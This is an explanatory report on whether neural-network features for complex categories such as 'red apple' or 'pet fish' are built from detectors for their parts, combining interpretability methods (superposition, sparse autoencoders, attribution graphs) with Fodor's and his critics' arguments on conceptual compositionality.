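# Must neural network features for complex categories be built from detectors for their parts?

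## What features are, and three things "built from parts" can mean

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. People don't choose the weights by hand and can't tell how the network does the task just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the network's internals. Researchers do much of this work by matching internal activity to properties of the input, and they call these matches features. For example, one unit responds to curves, and another pattern of activity appears when the text is in French.

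Many categories combine others, as "red apple" combines "red" and "apple". If some activity inside a network identifies red apples, it may depend on separate activity for red and for apple, or the network may have learned red apples as a category in their own right. People have claimed that such activity must depend on separate activity for the parts, that it usually does, and that it often does not.

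Whether a network builds its features from parts affects how much a person must learn to understand its internals. Suppose a network distinguishes 20 colours, 50 textures and 1,000 kinds of object. These 1,070 components combine into a million categories. If the network handles each combination through its components, a person who understands the components and how they combine understands all million categories. If it has separate machinery for each combination, there is no such shortcut. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says in *Distributed Representations* (2023) that composition lets people understand a network through a number of features that grows linearly, while the space of possible internal states grows exponentially. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), see no way to search or list that space unless it splits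 into independent components.

The hope for a finite list of parts is vaguer than it sounds. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a team that judged its collection of features to be orders of magnitude short of complete, without saying precisely what a complete set would be.

### Activations, directions and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. In a common design, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called its bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. That last step is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero.

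A layer of 512 neurons therefore turns each input into a list of 512 numbers. This list is a vector in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case where only one weight is nonzero. To measure how strongly an activation vector points along a direction, we multiply each neuron's activation by its weight in that direction and add up the products.

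Some neurons match properties of the input rather well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. To support this, they looked at the pictures that made the neurons fire, and they rotated a curve until one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation took over. They also worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, and set weights by hand to reproduce the behaviour. Other neurons in the same network don't match a single property. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic, and they are the main reason the field moved from studying neurons to studying directions.

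"Feature" has no single agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions and settled on none. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called features, from single neurons to nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). All of these uses share a deeper ambiguity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the property of the input that it stands for, such as being a curve. Philosophers call the inner item the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Explaining how simple vehicles combine into complex ones is therefore a separate research problem from explaining what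 makes a given vehicle stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things.

In this report, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activation space. A *detector* is a neuron, direction or other unit that is active mainly when a given property or category is present. For example, red may be a feature, and a neuron that fires on red things is a detector for it. Finding such a neuron is not enough to show that red is a feature, because its activity can correlate with red things without the network using it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore also ask for causal relevance, meaning that raising or suppressing the activity should change how the network responds to red things.

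### Linear representation and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has a fixed direction and that an activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. Elhage and colleagues give the familiar example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

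The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept a network represents, and the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form, for instance in experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. They also list enough counterexamples that the hypothesis is better treated as a useful approximation than as a law.

Even the strong form would not settle how a layer represents red apples. Elhage and colleagues remark that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A layer could have one direction for red apples, another for green apples and so on, or it could have one direction for red and one for apple, and it would be linear in both cases.

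A second hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network can represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles, and the network can use these for its features. Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, because a reading along one direction picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active at the same time. This interference is tolerable when features are rare, because they are seldom active together.

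In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, in which two features are stored in a single number h. Each feature is present independently with probability p. The value of h is 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. A ReLU can recover both features, because a positive h means the first is present and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both are present, since then h = 1 − 1 = 0, the same as when neither is. If p is 1 in 100, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the ReLU readout captures about 99% of the variation in each feature. The best purely linear readout captures half of that variation, however rare the features are.

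If the two features are red and apple, the one input on which the scheme fails is a red apple. This is a toy version of the tension Olah describes between superposition and composition. Features that rarely occur together can share space, but features that have to combine freely need their own. Superposition and composition can be mixed where only a few features are active at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. We would expect polysemantic neurons if it were true, but Barez and colleagues note that they can arise without it.

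### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer holds more features than neurons, their directions are hard to find by inspection. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units at a time. Its units are *latents*. Bricken and colleagues write the reconstruction as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector that the SAE reconstructs, and b is a vector that is the same for every input. Each latent i has a direction dᵢ of length one and an activation fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive and gives the amount of that direction in x. The SAE computes fᵢ(x) as a neuron would, by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. It then adds up the scaled directions to produce its reconstruction, x̂.

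Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The positive constant λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The directions must keep length one because otherwise training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors.

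A latent is a unit of the SAE, though, and need not correspond to a feature that the original network uses. Shi and colleagues treat what an SAE recovers as estimates of the network's features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that the decomposition is not unique, and Williams and colleagues doubt that researchers should expect a single correct decomposition. For a red apple, the sum above might contain one term for red apples, or separate terms for red and for apple. The result depends partly on the SAE, since larger SAEs can split a broad latent into several narrow ones.

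### Parts, properties and good instances

A category's "parts" can also be either physical parts or *component properties*, and the two are easy to confuse. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a car detector that takes its input from detectors for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. Wheels and windows are physical parts of a car, and each occupies its own region of the picture. Being red and being an apple are component properties of a red apple, and they belong to the same object in the same place. A network can detect a car by checking different regions and combining the results, but to detect a red apple it has to establish that one object has both properties. Because these tasks differ, the car detector is at best indirect evidence about red apples.

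Categories also have better and worse members. A *satisfier* of a concept is anything the concept is true of, and a *good instance* is a satisfier that is typical of the category and easy to recognise. A glossy red apple in a fruit bowl is a good instance of a red apple, while a half-eaten one in a dark cellar is only a satisfier. For combined categories, the good instances can be hard to predict from the components. The standard example is the pet fish, which Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, uses to set out a problem for theories that identify concepts with prototypes (summaries of what typical members are like). A goldfish or a guppy matches the prototype of a pet fish well, but that prototype is not simply the prototypes of a pet and a fish combined. A pike that someone has named and feeds by hand in a garden pond is both a pet and a fish, so it is a pet fish, but a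 detector that learned from goldfish might well miss it.

### A world of four objects

Most of the distinctions so far can be illustrated with just four objects: a red apple, a green apple, a red ball and a green ball. The example is adapted from the coloured shapes that Olah borrows from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A layer might encode the four objects in the three ways below, where the numbers in brackets are activations.

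| Object | One neuron per combination | One neuron for red, one for apple | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Green apple | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Red ball | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Green ball | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the middle code, the vector for the red apple is the sum of a direction for red, (1, 0), and a direction for apple, (0, 1). We can test a code for this kind of structure by checking whether going from green to red changes the vector by the same amount for an apple as for a ball. In the middle code, the change is (1, 0) both times. In the code with one neuron per combination, it is (1, −1, 0, 0) for apples and (0, 0, 1, −1) for balls, so no single red direction works for both.

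A linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that a researcher trains to predict some property, would still find red in that code by adding the first neuron to the third. Olah concludes that the code should nevertheless not count as having a "red" feature. The probe has found a direction that is active when red is present, which is a detector in the bare sense, but it has not shown that the network itself ever groups red apples with red balls. A probe can also fail when the information is present. In the code with arbitrary labels, an object is an apple exactly when its two activations are equal, and no weighted sum with a cut-off can pick that out.

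### Three claims

People who say that a red-apple detector is built from detectors for red and apple may have any of three things in mind.

The *conceptual claim* is that nobody can have the concept RED APPLE without having the concept RED. (Capitals mark concepts, as opposed to words or things.) It concerns what it takes to have a concept, whoever or whatever has it. The *mechanism claim* is that a network computes its red-apple detector from detectors for red and for apple, so it concerns causes inside the network. The *description claim* is that the network's representation of a red apple can be split into a representation of red and one of apple, so it concerns the form of the result.

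The conceptual claim can be true even when the mechanism claim is false. Suppose an orchard worker has both concepts and can explain that red apples are red. After years of picking, her visual system may have learned to respond to the look of a ripe red apple as a whole, without first detecting the colour and then the fruit. If so, the mechanism claim is false of the response that guides her picking, though her case is still consistent with the conceptual claim.

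In a small network, the mechanism claim can be true while the description claim is false. Suppose the first layer uses the middle code, with activation R for red and A for apple. A neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(R + A − 1), which is 1 for the red apple and 0 for the other three objects. Three more neurons do the same for the other combinations: ReLU(A − R) for the green apple, ReLU(R − A) for the red ball and ReLU(1 − R − A) for the green ball. The network has computed its red-apple detector from detectors for red and apple, so the mechanism claim is true. The description claim is true of the first layer but false of the second, which has one neuron per combination, so its vector for the red apple is not a sum of the required kind.

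Reverse the order and the results reverse. Suppose that the first layer has four neurons, each of which compares the whole picture with a stored template of one of the four objects. The second layer has a neuron that adds the outputs of the two red templates and another that adds the outputs of the two apple templates. This second layer uses the middle code, so the description claim holds of it. The mechanism claim is false, since the red-apple detector came straight from the pixels and the detector for red came later, partly *from* the red-apple detector. (The pixels do carry a value for red light, but that value is high for white paper too, so it is no detector for red.)

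There are four positions on these claims. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that complex concepts have simpler ones as constituents, so having the concept RED APPLE requires having the concept RED. Many interpretability researchers hold that trained networks compute their detectors for complex categories, layer by layer, from detectors for simpler properties. Others hold that a network can learn a detector for a complex category directly, without using detectors for its component properties. The fourth position, which is closest to the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents a red apple by adding its direction for red to its direction for apple, and needs no unit for the combination.

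## The argument that a complex concept requires its parts

The argument for the conceptual claim starts from what people can think and doesn't depend on any assumptions about neural networks. In *Concepts*, Fodor (1998) treats a concept as a particular item in the mind that can occur in many thoughts, much as a word can occur in many sentences. The thought that this apple is red and the thought that red paint is expensive both contain RED. He asks what concepts must be like if people can combine them as freely as they do.

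### Productivity and systematicity

*Productivity* is the ability to think indefinitely many thoughts. Someone who can think of a red apple can also think of a box with a red apple in it, a shelf with that box on it, and so on, within the limits of memory and patience. A finite brain can't store all of these thoughts in advance. *Systematicity* means that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, though they may be unable to think that Peter loves Mary if they can't think about Peter.

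Fodor explains both facts by *compositionality*, which means the content of a complex concept depends only on the contents of its constituents and how they are arranged. A finite stock of simple concepts, plus rules for combining them, then yields an unlimited number of complex ones. Anyone who can think one of the two thoughts about John and Mary can also think the other, because both have the same constituents in a different order.

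He admits that productivity is the weaker support. Nobody thinks infinitely many thoughts, so the claim is about what a mind could think if it had more memory and otherwise stayed the same. That makes sense for a computer whose program is separate from its memory, but less sense for a neural network, where adding memory means adding units, which arguably makes it a different network. Systematicity doesn't have this problem, because even a small repertoire can be systematic. The world of red and green apples and balls has only four things to think about, but a mind that could think of a red apple and a green ball and not of a red ball would still fail to be systematic.

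Fodor finds his best evidence in ordinary descriptions. A speaker can use "the brown cow" to pick out a cow she has never seen and can't name, because "brown" and "cow" each mean what they mean in any other phrase. "The Iron Duke" works differently, since a speaker can use it to refer to the Duke without knowing whether "iron" describes him.

Fodor presents this argument as an inference to the best explanation, so it is not a proof. Del Pinal (2015), in *The Semantic Architecture of the Faculty of Language*, grants that there are now reasonable explanations of productivity and systematicity that don't rely on compositionality. He rejects them because most predict stages of language learning that children never seem to go through. His evidence is about language, so it supports Fodor's argument only to the extent that thought works the same way.

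### From compositionality to RED APPLE

*Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality* (Rice 2013) distinguishes forward from reverse compositionality. Forward compositionality means that having BROWN and COW, and knowing how to combine them, is enough for having BROWN COW. Reverse compositionality means that anyone who has BROWN COW also has BROWN and COW. Systematicity depends on both. Someone who could think that Mary ate the fish without having separate concepts of Mary, eating and fish might not be able to think that the fish ate Mary, because they would have no separate concepts to rearrange. Rice expects some exceptions but concludes that most complex concepts must work this way.

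Fodor applied this to RED APPLE in his 1998 essay "There Are No Recognitional Concepts; Not Even RED". *The Fodorian Fallacy* (Recanati 2002) quotes the passage. He supposes that having RED requires meeting conditions A, B and C, while having RED APPLE requires meeting A, B, E, F and G. Somebody could then meet every condition for RED APPLE without meeting C, and so have RED APPLE without RED. If that were possible, the explanation of systematicity would fail, so Fodor concludes that it is impossible.

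This conclusion covers only concepts that have RED as a constituent. Orchard workers might have a single word, "rapple", for red apples, and a matching concept, RAPPLE, with no internal structure. RAPPLE applies to the same things as RED APPLE, but the argument allows a person to have it without having RED. Fodor could accept this. In *Having Concepts* (2004), he sees no reason to deny that BACHELOR is a simple concept, even though every bachelor is unmarried. He also counts TRIANGLE and CLOSED TRILATERAL (a closed figure with three sides) as different concepts, though every possible shape that falls under one also falls under the other. The conceptual claim therefore holds for RED APPLE, but we can't tell whether someone has RED APPLE or RAPPLE by watching her pick out red apples.

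### Why recognising good instances falls short

A long tradition identifies concepts with abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having the concept CAT might, on this view, amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. A *recognitional concept* is one that a person can have only if she can recognise its instances. Fodor argued that there are no recognitional concepts, although RED looks like an obvious example, since someone who can't tell red things from green ones seems to lack the concept.

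His main premise, which he calls the Compositionality Constraint, is that nothing can be essential to a concept unless it composes. As Recanati explains it, a property of a concept composes if the concept has it exactly when the complex concepts that contain the concept have it too. So if the ability to recognise red things is essential to RED, the ability to recognise red apples should be essential to RED APPLE, and it should come from the abilities that go with RED and APPLE.

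Fodor then argues that the theory can require, at most, that a person recognise good instances of a concept in favourable conditions. It can't require her to recognise every dog, because some dogs are too far away for their light ever to reach her, some died long ago without leaving a trace, and some might look so much like cats that no human could tell the difference.

But a good instance of a complex concept can be a poor instance of its parts. A goldfish is a poor example of a pet and a poor example of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Someone could recognize at a glance that trout and tuna are fish and that poodles and Siamese kittens are pets, and still be unable to recognize a goldfish as a pet fish. Red hair is another of Fodor's examples. Werning (2002), in *How to Compose Contents*, explains that it is red only by the standards of hair, so a good instance of red hair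 is usually a poor instance of red.

Favourable conditions for recognising the parts don't combine into favourable conditions for recognising the whole, either. Fodor gives the example of an invented Night-Flying Bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, but the best way to identify the bird might be by a song that it sings after dark and that almost nothing else sings. A person could be very good at recognising blue things and night-fliers without knowing the song.

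Fodor concludes that the ability to recognise good instances of a concept is not part of having it. Most people who have the concept RED can recognise red things, but on his view they would still have it if they couldn't. For him, having RED means being able to think about red things *as* red.

Satisfiers, by contrast, do compose. Anything that is both a pet and a fish, even the hand-fed pike, satisfies PET FISH, and nothing else does. This is also why Fodor rejects the suggestion that "pet fish" is an idiom like "red herring", since a red herring in an argument need not be red or a herring.

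### The pet fish and the minimum rule

The same problem arises for theories that identify a concept with a prototype. Fodor accepts the evidence that people have prototypes and calls their discovery one of cognitive science's successes. People confirm that a car is a vehicle faster than they confirm it for less typical examples, and children tend to learn the words for typical members first. People even rate 3 as a better odd number than 27, although ODD NUMBER has an exact definition. But Fodor denies that the prototype *is* the concept, because prototypes don't compose.

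The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith put the difficulty in numerical form in 1981. They considered prototype theory together with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. The standard rule for "and" in fuzzy logic takes the lower of the two degrees:

score as pet fish = min(score as pet, score as fish)

The scores below are invented, with 1 for a perfect example and 0 for something that is no example at all.

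| | Score as pet | Score as fish | Plausible score as pet fish | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Poodle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wild trout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eraser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule gives the right answer for everything except the goldfish. The minimum of two scores can't be higher than either of them, so the rule can't rate a goldfish higher as a pet fish than as a pet. Other simple rules fail too. Multiplying the scores gives 0.2, averaging them gives 0.45, and taking the higher one gives only 0.5. A more elaborate formula could give 0.9, but suppose a pet eel also scored 0.5 as a pet and 0.4 as a fish, and people thought it was a poor pet fish. Then no formula using only these two scores could be right about both animals.

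The minimum rule works if the numbers measure membership rather than typicality. A goldfish in a bowl is fully a pet and fully a fish, so its score as a pet fish is min(1, 1) = 1.

Psychologists and linguists have tried to repair the theory. In 1984, Smith and Osherson replaced the single score with a list of weighted features. To get a prototype for PURPLE APPLE, they replace red with purple in the list for APPLE and give the colour more weight. Fodor objects that the weight would have to be infinite, because a purple apple can't fail to be purple, whereas an apple can fail to be red. He thinks that the logical form of PURPLE APPLE sets this weight, and that a prototype has no logical form. Replacing one feature also leaves too much unchanged. If the prototype of a nurse is female, the prototype of a male nurse differs from it in other typical features as well as sex.

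The linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee later proposed rescaling one concept to fit the other. A striped apple is a poor example of a striped thing compared with a zebra, but it may be as striped as apples get. Suppose apples range from 0 to 0.4 on a scale of stripedness. Dividing by 0.4 gives the most striped apple a score of 1, which seems right. Fodor objects that the range comes from the world, not from the concepts. For example, the concepts RED and FIRE ENGINE don't specify what shade people paint fire engines. He also thinks the method is circular, because picking the right things to compare requires already knowing that a striped apple is both striped and an apple.

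Some of those who proposed these repairs thought that prototypes failed to combine only in exotic cases, which would be hard for any theory. Fodor and Lepore (1996) defended the objection against them in *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish*. The concept NOT A CAT makes the failures hard to dismiss as exotic. It is clear, but bagels, erasers and Tuesdays are all excellent examples of it, and they have nothing in common except that they aren't cats. Fodor concedes that people find some non-members better examples than others (a chair is a better non-bird than a butterfly is), but he doubts that CHAIR OR BUTTERFLY has typical instances in the same way.

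The objection refutes the view that a complex concept's prototype is derived from the prototypes of its components alone. It doesn't rule out that the prototype could be derived from them together with other knowledge.

### Inheriting an ability that doesn't compose

François Recanati, a philosopher of language, accepts most of Fodor's premises. He agrees that having RED APPLE requires having RED and that recognitional abilities don't compose. But he thinks the ability to recognise red things could still be essential to RED.

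Recanati distinguishes two ways in which a complex concept might inherit a requirement from its constituents. Suppose that having the concept RED requires being able to recognise red things. Anyone who has RED APPLE also has RED, because RED is a constituent of RED APPLE, so she can recognise red things. This is *simple inheritance*. Under *compositional inheritance*, having RED APPLE would also require being able to recognise red apples, and that ability would have to derive from the abilities to recognise red things and apples. In Recanati's own example, a person who has WATER TANK must have WATER, and perhaps must be able to recognise water, but she could fail to recognise a water tank.

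Recanati thinks that Fodor's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "inherit". Someone could have RED APPLE without RED only if simple inheritance failed, but Fodor's examples are all failures of compositional inheritance.

Fodor answered critics of this kind in the sequel to his essay. He argued that unless everything essential to a concept composes, we can't explain why complex concepts inherit the requirements of their constituents and can only stipulate that they do. Recanati replies that no stipulation is needed, because Fodor already holds that RED is a constituent of RED APPLE, and simple inheritance follows from that alone.

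Recanati seems to have the better argument. Suppose that having PET requires recognising typical pets, that having FISH requires recognising typical fish, and that having PET FISH requires only having PET and FISH and being able to combine them. Someone who has PET and FISH and can combine them then has PET FISH, even if she can't recognise typical pet fish such as goldfish, and anyone who has PET FISH also has PET and FISH. So compositionality holds in both directions. Fodor's argument does refute a theory on which *every* concept comes with its own recognition test, but it doesn't show that no concept has one.

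Werning's criticism of Fodor's own theory supports the same conclusion. Roughly, Fodor holds that DOG means dogs because dogs reliably cause it to occur. Werning objects that reliability doesn't compose either. Suppose a concept must respond to its instances at least 90% of the time, and that ROBOT responds to 95% of robots and DOG to 93% of dogs. If the errors are independent, both respond to a robot dog only about 88% of the time (0.95 × 0.93), so ROBOT DOG misses the 90% threshold even though its constituents meet it. Fodor could reply that only simple concepts need a reliable causal link, and that complex concepts get their reference from their constituents. But that is very close to what Recanati says about recognition, and it's hard to see why Fodor should be allowed this reply if his opponents aren't.

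Dahlgrün (2010), in *The Notion of a Recognitional Concept and Other Confusions*, makes a harsher criticism, arguing that Fodor's attacks rest on fallacies and confusions and that the theory of recognitional concepts was never sensible. Dahlgrün also argues that the theory is unrelated to the defining idea of concept empiricism, that concepts have their basis in perception. If that is right, Fodor's argument does little to undermine empiricism even if it is sound. A concept could consist of stored perceptual material, and someone could still have it without being able to recognise good instances.

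Fodor has another argument against identifying concepts with sorting abilities, and it doesn't depend on composition. Suppose all dogs bark and nothing else does. A person who has the concept BARKER but not DOG could then sort dogs from everything else without a mistake. We could find out which concept she is using by asking how she would sort a dog that didn't bark, but no such test would work for TRIANGLE and CLOSED TRILATERAL, which apply to the same things in every possible case. Fodor concludes that sorting shows someone has DOG only if she sorts things *as dogs*, which she can't do unless she already has DOG. This argument shows that sorting correctly isn't enough for having a concept, but it doesn't count against Recanati's position because it doesn't show that sorting is unnecessary.

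### Combining prototypes with the help of memory

The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends the view that Fodor attacks. His version bears directly on neural networks because he holds that concepts *are* detectors. As Rice describes the theory, a person stores perceptual representations of dogs, gorillas and so on, and links them into networks in long-term memory. To think about dogs, she retrieves a small selection from the relevant network that suits the context and represents the whole category. Prinz calls this selection a proxytype. Without a context, she uses a default proxytype, which resembles a prototype.

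Prinz's account of how concepts combine has three stages. A person who encounters "pet fish" first searches her memory for a representation that already fits. If she finds none, she combines the default proxytypes for "pet" and "fish", either by replacing features, as when purple replaces the usual color in "purple apple", or by pooling the most important features of both. Finally, she uses background knowledge to fill gaps and remove inconsistencies. This lets her infer that apartment dogs are probably quiet, although quietness isn't typical of apartments or dogs.

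This easily explains the goldfish example. Most people have seen goldfish in bowls, so they retrieve that memory instead of working out an answer from PET and FISH. But it also means that people rely on pure composition only when they have no relevant memories or knowledge. Prinz can still say that anyone who has PET and FISH is *able* to combine them, and this may be all that productivity requires. Fodor, however, thinks a theory of concepts must ensure that the contents of PET and FISH always determine the content of PET FISH, and Prinz's theory doesn't.

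Such a concept might also cover too few things. Rice points out that default proxytypes miss unusual members of a category. If the default for "grandmother" has grey hair, glasses and a fondness for baking, it won't detect Tina Turner. Similarly, PET FISH might exclude the pike. That depends on what gives a detector its content, but it is a risk on Prinz's own theory, which appeals to what reliably triggers the detector.

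Psychological work on how concepts combine fits better with Prinz than with Fodor. Keil and Wilson (2000), in *The Concept Concept*, give the example of an arctic bicycle, which people expect to have studded tyres even though these are not typical of arctic things or of bicycles. Experiments by Johnson and Keil showed that such features are predictable. Changing the causal and explanatory links between the features of the component concepts changes which features emerge in the combination. Keil and Wilson complain that Fodor's theory, on which most everyday concepts have no internal structure, explains none of this.

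Fodor can answer that an arctic bicycle with smooth tyres is still an arctic bicycle. People expect studs because they know about ice, and that expectation doesn't help determine what the concept applies to. He would be right about satisfiers, but his answer doesn't explain the psychologists' findings. Del Pinal proposes that most words have one component that determines what they apply to and another that doesn't but still contributes to some combinations. If concepts were like this, satisfiers could compose as strictly as Fodor wants, while typical features came partly from other sources.

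### What this implies for detectors

Fodor thought that neural networks were a poor model of thought because their representations have no constituents. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, answered that networks can combine representations by adding vectors. In the strict sense at issue, which Werning sets out, one state is a constituent of another if it must occur whenever the other does. A layer with one neuron per combination has no constituents by this test, because the red-apple neuron can fire while every other neuron is silent. A layer with one neuron for red and one for apple does better, because its usual pattern of activity for a red apple can't occur unless the red neuron fires.

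Fodor's argument implies that if a network has the concept RED APPLE, it has the concept RED. This supports the conceptual claim but doesn't limit how the network detects red apples. To reach the mechanism claim, we would also have to assume that detectors are concepts, so that a red-apple detector is the concept RED APPLE and must come with a red detector. Even that wouldn't be quite enough, because the red detector could come later in the network than the red-apple detector, as it did in the network that compared pictures with stored templates.

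Fodor himself gives reasons to reject the added premise. A detector sorts its inputs, and does so best on good instances in favourable conditions. Fodor says that no concept consists in that sort of ability. A detector that fires on red apples could also be responding to something that happens to accompany them, as the person with BARKER responds to barking. Recanati's objection doesn't support the premise, since he argues only that recognition may be required for having RED, and something required for a concept need not be the concept. Keil and Wilson suggest a further requirement. They would hesitate to say that an organism had RED if it could see only red things and couldn't think about any other colour, and a red detector by itself is in much the same position.

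The pet fish even gives a reason to expect that some detectors *can't* come from detectors for their components in the simplest way. Suppose that a network has a pet detector and a fish detector whose activations match the scores in the table, and that one further neuron reads only these two. We want its total (the weighted sum plus the bias) to be positive for the goldfish, so that it fires, but not for the poodle, the trout or the eraser. But the goldfish's activations are a weighted average of the other three:

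(0.5, 0.4) = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 0)

The neuron's total for the goldfish is therefore the same weighted average of its totals for the poodle, the trout and the eraser. If none of those is positive, the total for the goldfish can't be positive either, so no choice of weights will work.

The difficulty disappears if each of the two detectors responds equally to every member of its category. The goldfish's activations are then (1, 1), and a single neuron can pick it out, as with the red apple. A network whose detectors respond more strongly to good examples could instead use an extra layer, add a detector for glass bowls, or learn the look of a goldfish directly. We would have to examine a trained network's weights to find out which of these it does.

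## The case that networks compute complex detectors from simpler ones

Researchers can find out how a network detects something by following the weights backwards from the detector and checking what the units that feed it respond to. Those units often detect simpler things. Based on such findings, Olah and colleagues proposed that weights connect a network's features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms. This circuits view supports the mechanism claim for complex categories, at least as a rule with exceptions.

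The layered structure of neural networks gives some reason to expect them to compute complex detectors from simpler ones. Each layer computes from the outputs of earlier layers, and many later detectors can use the same early one. A network that already detects wheels can use the same neurons to detect cars, lorries and bicycles, which takes fewer weights than learning each vehicle's appearance from scratch.

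### Reading the weights of a car detector

InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, applies each neuron at many positions across the image. The connection between two neurons in neighbouring layers is therefore a small grid of weights, such as 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. Activity of the earlier neuron at a given position excites the later neuron if the weight for that position is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

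The grids for the curve detectors are easy to read. Each detector gets most of its input from earlier neurons that respond to lines and simpler curves. The positive weights form a curve, so the neuron responds to a matching tangent at every point along it. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. Olah and colleagues don't understand the role of the many smaller weights.

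The car detector is in a later layer, and its grids also depend on position. It gets input from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. As a simplified example, suppose a window in the top half adds 1 to the neuron's total, a wheel in the bottom half adds 1, and the bias is −1. An upright car then gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the neuron fires. A wheel alone in the bottom half gives 0, and an upside-down car gives −1 because its windows and wheels are in the wrong halves.

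This is good evidence that the network builds its car detector from detectors for car parts. The weights are the network's own, and nobody had to train a second network to interpret them. But these are physical parts, so the example doesn't show whether networks combine component properties in the same way.

Reading weights from neuron to neuron also stops working one layer later. There, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of using another neuron just for cars. Olah and colleagues call this an example of superposition, which works here as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. Neurons in language models are typically polysemantic too, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, so researchers tracing circuits there need units other than neurons.

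### How an attribution graph works

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one. Their attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. Their MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons, process each token's vector separately.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLP neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like an SAE, this is a separately trained network, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of rebuilding the activations it reads. Each unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues call these units features, but they are latents in the same sense as an SAE's.

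The transcoder makes mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that bring the outputs back into exact agreement with the original model's. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The input to each latent is then a simple sum:

input to t = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier latent s, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection from s to t on this prompt. Tokens and error nodes contribute to the sum in the same way. Latent t is active if the sum exceeds t's threshold.

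An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions, with an arrow from s to t for each product aₛwₛₜ. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it to the nodes that most affect the output. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then manually group latents that have similar roles.

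### Two conjunctions in an addition problem

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million latents. One of their prompts was "calc: 36+59=", which the model correctly completes with 95.

The graph for this prompt has two main routes. On one, latents for a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9 drive a latent for adding two such numbers, labeled "_6 + _9". That latent drives another for a sum that ends in 5. On the other route, latents for the rough sizes of the two numbers drive a latent for a sum near 92. Both routes then drive latents for a sum that ends in 95.

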